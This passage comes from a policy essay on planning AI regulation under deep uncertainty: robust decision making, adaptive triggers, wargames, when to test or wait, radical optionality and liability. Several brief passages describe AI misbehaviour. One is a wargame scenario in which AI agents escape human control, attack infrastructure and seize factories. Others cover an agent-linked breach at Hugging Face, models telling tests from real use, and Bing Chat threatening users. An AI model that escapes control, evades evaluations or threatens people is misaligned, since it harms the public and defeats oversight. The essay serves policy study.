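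A computer then calculates how the policy would perform under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, each representing one future. Nobody has to estimate how likely each future is.

Next, analysts look for what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. Statistical software searches for a short description that fits most of the futures in which the policy fails and few of those in which it succeeds. For a water policy, the description might be "rainfall drops and imports become expensive."

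The analysts revise the policy to address that weakness and test it against the futures again. They compare the remaining policies by what each costs and where it still fails, using regret or a simpler count of failures, and repeat the process until the decision-makers settle on a robust policy. People consider probabilities only at the end, if at all, to judge how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify paying for more protection.

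### Eighteen invented futures

A small example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how this could work for AI. A government requires developers to test new models for dangers, and its regulators respond to whatever the tests find. It is uncertain about three things:

- **Rate of progress:** the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 12 months (slow), 6 months (medium) or 3 months (fast).
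- **Warning:** tests reveal a danger four doublings before it becomes serious (early), two doublings before (late), or only once it is serious (none).
- **Cooperation:** countries work together closely or hardly at all.

These make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 futures. The time available for regulators to respond is the number of doublings multiplied by the months each doubling takes.

| Rate of progress | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
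|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 48 months | 24 months | 0 months |
| Medium | 24 months | 12 months | 0 months |
| Fast | 12 months | 6 months | 0 months |

Suppose regulators need 10 months to put a safeguard in place if countries cooperate and 20 months if they do not. The testing-only policy fails wherever regulators need more time than they have. With cooperation, it fails in four futures: the three without warning, and the one with fast progress and late warning. Without cooperation, it fails in six, because 12 months is no longer enough. In total, it fails in 10 of the 18 futures.

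The description "no warning" fits six futures, and the policy fails in all of them. "Little cooperation" also fits six failures, but it is a worse description because it fits three futures where the policy succeeds as well. In the four failures that "no warning" leaves out, the tests reveal the danger in advance, but regulators finish too late. Anyone can see these patterns in a table this small, but finding them among thousands of futures takes software.

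The two groups of failures need different amendments. To respond faster, the government could draft emergency rules and agree in advance with other countries on who may halt a release. If this halves the response times, to 5 and 10 months, the number of failures drops from ten to seven. The six futures without warning still fail, because regulators have no time to respond.

For those, the government could require developers to restrict each new model to a small group of users for six months. Suppose this limits any harm while regulators respond, and so adds six months to every figure in the table.

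| Policy | Failures in 18 futures | Delay to each full release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 10 | none |
| Testing and a prepared response | 7 | none |
| Testing and restricted release | 9 | 6 months |
| Testing, a prepared response and restricted release | 3 | 6 months |
| The same with a longer restriction | 0 | 10 months |

Restricted release does little on its own, because six months is too short for regulators who have not prepared. With both amendments, the plan fails only in the three futures that combine no warning with little cooperation. Restricting release for ten months would make the plan work in those too, but it would delay the benefits of AI by another four months in every future, including the 15 in which six months is enough. Officials would have to decide whether the three remaining futures are likely enough to justify the extra delay.

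Counting the futures in which a policy fails is useful mainly for finding where the policy is weak. Three failures in 18 futures do not mean a one in six chance of failure, because nothing shows that the futures are equally likely.

### Signposts and triggers

The government can start with one of these policies and switch later. Under an adaptive plan, it takes the steps needed now, chooses signposts to monitor, and sets triggers, which are the signpost values at which it will change policy. Planners who use adaptive pathways work out a sequence of such changes. They identify the point at which each policy would stop being good enough, the policies that could replace it, and the time the switch would take.

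In the example, the government could begin with a prepared response and six months of restricted release. Its signposts might be the rate of progress, the state of international agreements, and whether tests or users first discovered each recent danger. The trigger for extending the restriction to ten months might be that tests missed two serious dangers in a year while no agreement with the other leading AI countries was in force. If the extension needed a law that took a year to pass, the government would have to pass the law beforehand or set an earlier trigger. Some first steps, such as letting developers publish models for anyone to download, rule out later ones.

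Researchers disagree about whether triggers should work automatically. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies plan for slower, steady and faster AI progress. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. The bodies would also review all their arrangements every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that the framework is untested.

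Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also want concrete triggers, but mainly as signals to reassess plans. Their RAND report, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, defines artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. They suggest that officials revise any plan based on slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. But they caution against treating such signs as "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of setting thresholds in advance and of knowing what response will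 suit the circumstances.

This is a fair warning about large measures, such as halting a whole industry because of one test result, but it is less persuasive for small ones. For example, an automatic pause at OpenAI's first warning signs might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Governments and companies could make small, reversible responses automatic, and have the triggers for larger ones start a review with a deadline.

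The right signpost also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security rules on what models can do in tests before release, and would base aid to workers on actual job losses and wages. But governments must start setting up retraining and unemployment insurance before those job losses occur, because these programs take years to build.

### A water plan in Southern California

RDM has a longer record outside AI. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan to increase its groundwater use by 75 percent and add six times as much recycled water as it was then using. The plan did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND helped the agency re-examine it two years later.

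RAND ran the plan through a computer model under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, and how well the agency would carry out its plans. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. It failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases. The plan generally did well unless three of the six uncertain factors turned out badly together: there was at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

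RAND then tested an adaptive version. The agency would take the same first steps, but every five years it would compare projected supply with projected demand, and act if the gap exceeded a set threshold. This alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose to add more recycling and storage of water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build support for the plan even among customers who doubted climate change.

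Most of the gain in the model came from the commitment to check and correct the plan, which accounted for about 90 of the 95 failures removed. These figures count modeled failures, so they do not measure how well the plan worked in practice. The gain depends on the problem developing slowly and visibly. A water shortage that builds up over decades leaves time for a check every five years. In the AI example, monitoring alone would not help in the futures where harm comes without warning.

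### What people have tried with AI

No full application of RDM to AI safety policy appears to have been published. The closest study, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), used RDM to examine thousands of possible futures and ask how governments could use automation policy to support growth while limiting wealth inequality. It does not cover loss of control or weapons.

Paz calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and values it for revealing unintended effects and the ways people adapt to rules, rather than for prediction. Writers on AI safety forums have made more specific proposals. One suggests that a small team build software that generates tens of thousands of futures, and that policy organisations adapt the software to test their own plans. Another would model governments, companies and users as separate agents, each with its own aims, and observe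 how they respond to a rule. Both are still only proposals, and the writers would have to model how policies affect results almost from scratch, while RAND could start from existing software for modelling water systems.

Researchers have done much more with exercises in which people act out a crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over four years, in which players explore possible futures for AI. The researchers stress how destabilising races between developers became in the games, and how important international cooperation was in limiting catastrophic risks.

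RAND runs a larger series called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on the series, reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* web page now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds. Each exercise lasts two hours and usually has ten to 16 participants, many of whom play senior officials advising the American president. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, then receive news that usually makes it worse, and discuss it again. The aim is to learn what information, abilities and plans a government would wish it had prepared.

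*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work with China at once to shut down networks if an AI system had escaped human control. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun to take over factories.

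The participants were, in effect, looking for a robust policy. They identified steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also wanted a quick way to identify an attacker, backup systems for essential services, and a response plan written in advance. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. OpenAI's delay in connecting its own agents with the Hugging Face breach suggests that the need to trace attacks quickly is real.

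Participants disagreed more in other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. More information about the technology might narrow this disagreement, but part of it is about which danger matters more.

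In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 119 participants in ten exercises faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Participants in all three scenarios wanted to find out faster what was happening, and being able to do so would help against many harms they had not discussed.

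The exercises show what experienced people notice and what they feel they lack, but they cannot show which policy would work, because the designers decide what follows from the participants' choices rather than calculating it with a model. The exercises could still supply options to test and uncertainties to vary in RDM. Mengesha's proposed registry would similarly use scenarios to find gaps in plans.

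### Futures that the model leaves out

The main objection to RDM is that a model generates only futures its builders allowed for. Running it a million times explores more combinations of the factors they included, but it does not add any they left out. In the example with 18 futures, the shortest warning is zero months. Suppose instead that an AI system does serious harm for a year after its full release before anyone notices. Regulators would then start a year late, and all five policies would fail, including the last one, which has no failures in the table.

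Lempert and colleagues reply that RDM uses models for "mapping assumptions to consequences", not as accurate pictures of the world, so that people can see which assumptions a plan depends on and argue about those.

Their second case is the 2007 debate in Congress over whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the amount a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. The guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption.

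In the AI example, the case for extending the restriction from six months to ten depends on the assumption that restricted release works even when countries hardly cooperate. But a developer abroad could ignore the restriction. If restricted release gained no time in those futures, the combined policy would fail in four futures instead of three, and the longer delay would prevent no failures.

The reply is a convincing defence of how RDM uses models, but it does not supply the missing futures. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues hoped that a large enough set of futures would include one similar enough to what actually happened to guide the choice of policy, even if what happened was a surprise. This is plausible for an unforeseen harm that acts through something already in the model. The 18 futures do not specify a particular harm, so they already include a danger that nobody has imagined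 and that gives no warning, much as sprinklers cover fires with unknown causes. The hope is much less plausible for a harm that works in a way the model cannot represent.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) favours using several models and involving the public and decision-makers in the analysis. This should help because a second group may include something the first left out. But the models have to be different. If many organisations adapted the same software, as one of the forum proposals suggests, their plans would share its omissions, which would be a common-cause failure.

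People in an exercise can also raise a factor that a model has no variable for. In two runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants chose to discuss how the public might react, and in the second half they considered how people might act on their own to defend themselves against the AI agents.

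## Should governments act now or wait for evidence?

A government that has planned for many futures still has to decide when to act. If it regulates AI before the dangers are clear, it may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, people may already have been harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". It resembles Collingridge's dilemma, which is about technology becoming entrenched, except that here the rules can become entrenched too.

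Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI announced its o3 model after the writers of the first full *International AI Safety Report* had finished in December 2024 but before they published in January, so Bengio (2025) had to add a note. The model had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He concluded that policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence.

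AI companies have already had to decide whether to act on unconfirmed dangers. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If that danger turns out not to exist, the companies can remove the safeguards within days, but a legislature can rarely repeal a law that fast.

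### The case for waiting

Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), give several examples in *Radical Optionality* of rules that came too early. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The government largely left the early internet alone, an approach Winter and Bullock think looks better in hindsight.

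A more recent example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. If the bill had become law, its threshold would have been out of date within months, and changing it would have taken another law.

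Early rules can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. Delaying medical AI could also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the patients it would have saved.

Some people therefore want a high standard of evidence before governments act. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should add new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The same year, seventeen researchers, including Arvind Narayanan, took the more moderate position that strong evidence is needed only for "highly committal" policies. This leaves room for lighter measures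 in the meantime.

Not every early rule is hard to undo. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The proposal rested on an executive order, and the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A decision to wait can also be hard to undo. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, before any federal rules existed to replace theirs. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1, but if it had passed, reversing it would have required a new act of Congress.

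### Rules that produce evidence

The case for waiting depends on evidence accumulating in the meantime. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions whether it will, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it.

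The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. Researchers can quickly check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes them is harder to detect and easier to neglect. A harm that nobody has thought of is an extreme case, since nobody is collecting data on it.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They also object that five of the seventeen researchers had company affiliations not listed in their article. A later note on the article acknowledged unlisted affiliations without giving details. These omissions are a good reason to check the researchers' claims carefully, but they do not show that the researchers are wrong about highly committal policies.

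Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

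They list 15 such measures, including requirements that developers register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. A government can adopt any of these without first specifying which harm it fears. Mistakes in rules like these also tend to do little harm. For example, the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so a ban based on that amount could stop useful and harmless systems. If a government uses the amount only to decide who must register, the worst result is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

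This seems right about registration and incident reports, but some of the 15 measures are more burdensome. An external risk assessment, for example, takes time and gives outsiders access to valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures, but a smaller company may not have the staff to carry them out. The evidence will also have gaps, because developers can report only the incidents that somebody notices.

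### What delay costs

Even with good process rules, governments will often have to act on partial information. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes do so deliberately, for example by tightening a safety standard after interim results from an attempt to make a model misbehave, rather than waiting for the final report. They reason partly from pandemics. Closing a border works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves.

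One argument for acting early is that when a harm is likely to spread quickly and exponentially, the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early action often grow only linearly. Suppose a fault in an AI agent damages one company this week, the number of damaged companies doubles every week, and each company loses $1 million. Restricting the agent would cost its users $20 million a week. After w weeks, the fault would have done 2^w million dollars of damage, and the restriction would have cost 20w million dollars.

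| Weeks | Damage without a restriction | Cost of a restriction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $32 million | $100 million |
| 7 | $128 million | $140 million |
| 8 | $256 million | $160 million |
| 12 | $4,096 million | $240 million |

For the first seven weeks, waiting leads to smaller losses than restricting. After that, the losses from waiting quickly become much larger. Doubt about whether the fault is real changes this less than one might expect. If there is only a one in ten chance that it is real, the expected damage is a tenth of the figures in the table, but by the twelfth week it still exceeds the losses from the restriction, only about four weeks later than if the fault were certain.

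The argument does not apply to harms that grow by a constant amount. If a biased hiring program rejects 100 good applicants a month, each month of delay adds another 100 rejections, whether the delay comes early or late. Exponential growth also stops once a fault has reached every system it can.

The losses from early action may also compound. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises economists' model of how AI could speed up the research that improves AI. In the model, automating 13 percent of work across all sectors is enough to trigger explosive economic growth. Nobody has observed such growth, and one of the economists now works at Anthropic. But if the model is roughly right, a rule that delayed the process by a year would lose society far more than one year of today's benefits. Kolt and colleagues' claim therefore supports modest precautions,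 such as the extra guardrails in their example, better than it supports halting AI development.

### When is a test worth its cost?

Waiting is most useful when a government can learn something in the meantime and could not undo a mistake. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose a government can approve an AI system now or hold it back for a test period. Releasing the system is worth 100 if it is safe and −400 if it is harmful, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful. The expected value of releasing it now is

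0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

The test period costs 15, mostly in delayed benefits. If the system is harmful, the test reveals this with probability d, and the government then keeps it off the market, for a payoff of 0. Assuming the test never condemns a safe system, the expected value of testing first is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 400 − 15 = 35 + 40d.

The expected value is 50 without testing, 75 with a perfect test, and 35 with a useless one. Testing raises the expected value only if 35 + 40d is more than 50, so d must exceed 37.5 percent.

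Unknown unknowns reduce d. Suppose the testers detect 90 percent of the harms they have thought of and none of the others. If the harms they have thought of make up half the danger, d is 45 percent and testing is just worthwhile, with an expected value of 53. If those harms make up only 40 percent, d is 36 percent and the government would do slightly better to skip the test. NASA's engineers found that for new and complex systems, the calculated risk was typically a fifth of the total. If the same were true of AI, even perfect detection of the listed harms would give a d of only 20 percent. The comparison is loose, because many of the causes NASA missed were known but underestimated, but it suggests that a test of listed harms may not be worth the delay.

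The government could conclude that it should stop testing or use a different kind of test. A staged release could raise d, because it can reveal harms that nobody listed. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test may miss even harms that its designers had in mind.

The conclusion changes if the possible harm is much worse, say a loss of 4,000. Releasing the system untested now then has an expected value of −310, so the government would do better never to release it. Testing first and releasing the system if it passes has an expected value of −325 + 400d, which is positive only if d is above about 81 percent. If the test is weaker than that, the government has reason to keep holding the system back until a better test exists.

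If instead people could withdraw the system after a loss of only 100, releasing it now would be worth 80 and waiting for even a perfect test would be worth 75, so no test would justify the delay. A government therefore needs to know whether it could reverse a harm. Collingridge's warning signs of inflexibility can help it judge this without first listing the possible harms.

### Radical optionality

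Winter and Bullock want governments to keep as many choices open as possible, a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announced the essay, sets out four assumptions behind it:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
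2. People are profoundly uncertain about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how best to handle them.
3. A technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

The case for acting now depends mostly on the fourth assumption. If a government could hire experts and set up secure laboratories in a month, it would lose little by waiting for better evidence.

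The first group of measures would give governments more information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details confidentially to a government agency. Auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and companies followed them. The law would also protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of security flaws that software makers did not know about. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

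They would also have agencies, rather than legislatures, define which models the rules cover, because agencies can update a definition much faster. An agency could have replaced SB 1047's cost threshold after DeepSeek's release. Some rules could be conditional, like companies' if-then commitments.

Governments would also need people who can test models. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. They suggest a reserve of outside experts the American government could call on in an emergency. They also want stronger security at AI companies, because a government cannot decide how a model should be used once a foreign power has stolen it.

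Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they want governments to spend an "extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that a measure that will probably be wasted can still be worthwhile if it has a small chance of improving how such an important change turns out. This is reasonable for money, which rich countries have plenty of, but less so for political capital. By their count, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so pursuing a measure that probably won't help may displace one that would.

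### Objections from both sides

People who want strict rules immediately object that radical optionality prepares for danger without limiting it. Bullock (2026) accepts that someone confident in the benefits of strict regulation will think the strategy does not go far enough, but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo. Bullock adds that an international ban on developing the most advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

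The test-period example shows why this answer is incomplete. Its formula assumes that the government can keep a harmful system off the market. If an agency discovers the harm but neither it nor the company stops the release, the expected value is 35 however good the test was. Information and expertise help only if someone can act on them in time. Winter and Bullock expect governments to act once the need is clear, but they do not say what evidence would make it clear. OpenAI had the evidence and the power to stop its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach but did not act.

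Libertarians object that officials given new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mainly provide information and staff and are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark supports all their recommendations but doubts this reply. He notes that a determined government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters intended. His doubt seems strongest about the flexible definitions. An agency that can decide each year which companies a law covers has real power over them, even if the law requires only reports.

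Casper and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that process rules are a slippery slope to heavier regulation. They argue that if information from companies leads to stricter rules, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive. This is a good answer if policymakers respond to evidence, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects a hostile government to search its reports for a pretext for stricter rules.

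Winter and Bullock share the concern about abuse, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. In their view, the American government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They also note that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to take these same steps, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model. Leaving such powers out makes abuse less likely, but it also makes the strategy least useful in sudden emergencies, when a government would have no time to pass a law.

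### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, courts may make a company compensate the people it injures, even for a type of injury that no regulator listed and nobody predicted. Under strict liability, the victims do not have to prove that the company was careless. Bullock describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that combines strict liability for certain harms with compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses. The proposal aims to make AI companies bear the cost of the risks they create, which would give them a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions.

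Liability can also discourage companies from recording what they find. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later be used against the company in court. They therefore want the law to require developers to document risks and safeguards, and to let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. A company that had done much less than its competitors to look for unexpected behaviour would then be in a weak position in court, even if nobody had foreseen the harm.

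The threat of paying damages deters a company less when the damage would exceed what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion develops a system with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely, although the safeguard would be worth $10 billion to society.

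Compulsory insurance raises the amount available to victims, and an insurer may demand safeguards before it covers a company. But insurers have limited money too. They also need some basis for setting premiums, and a harm nobody has thought of has no record of past claims, which was Knight's point about uncertainty. An insurer might respond by charging high premiums, capping payouts, or excluding unfamiliar harms. The government could cover losses above the cap, as the American government does for terrorism insurance, but taxpayers would then bear the worst risks, and the company would have less reason to avoid them.

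Punitive damages could help if a company first caused a minor accident that nearly became a catastrophe. A court could then make the company pay heavily while it still had the money, but only if the court recognised how much worse the accident could have been. Liability therefore works best for harms that are unforeseen but limited, and rules that apply before release have to deal with the rest.

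### What the EU and American states have adopted

Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared in February 2025, the EU had gone furthest with rules that produce evidence. They judged that it had adopted nine of their 15 measures fully and five partly, while the United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. None of the seven let courts compare companies' documents in the way they suggest. The EU has since added its code of practice, under which developers write a safety framework and a separate report on each model, and in some cases send them to the European AI Office.

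By late 2026, New York had passed the RAISE Act, which, like California's law, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies. The legal news site Mondaq reported in April that the act would take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require much less detail than the European code. Winter and Bullock think this is sensible because states generally lack the capacity to protect and analyse confidential reports. They would prefer the federal government to collect those reports.

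The EU's AI Act is flexible in some respects and rigid in others. The AI Office has considerable discretion over which models pose systemic risk, but the Act commits the EU to regulating models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether somebody who modifies a model has created a new one with its own legal duties. Kolt and colleagues also point out that the Act does not specify what information would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems, or to remove one. They think this vagueness may be an advantage, because they prefer open-ended standards.

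Whistleblower protection is weakest for dangers that no law mentions. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but it generally does not protect those who report a danger that breaks no EU law. California's new protections for reporting catastrophic risks cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address those risks. An engineer on another team who reported a danger that nobody had listed might therefore have no protection unless the company had also broken a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, would protect anyone who told the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, but Congress had not passed it when Winter and Bullock wrote in April.
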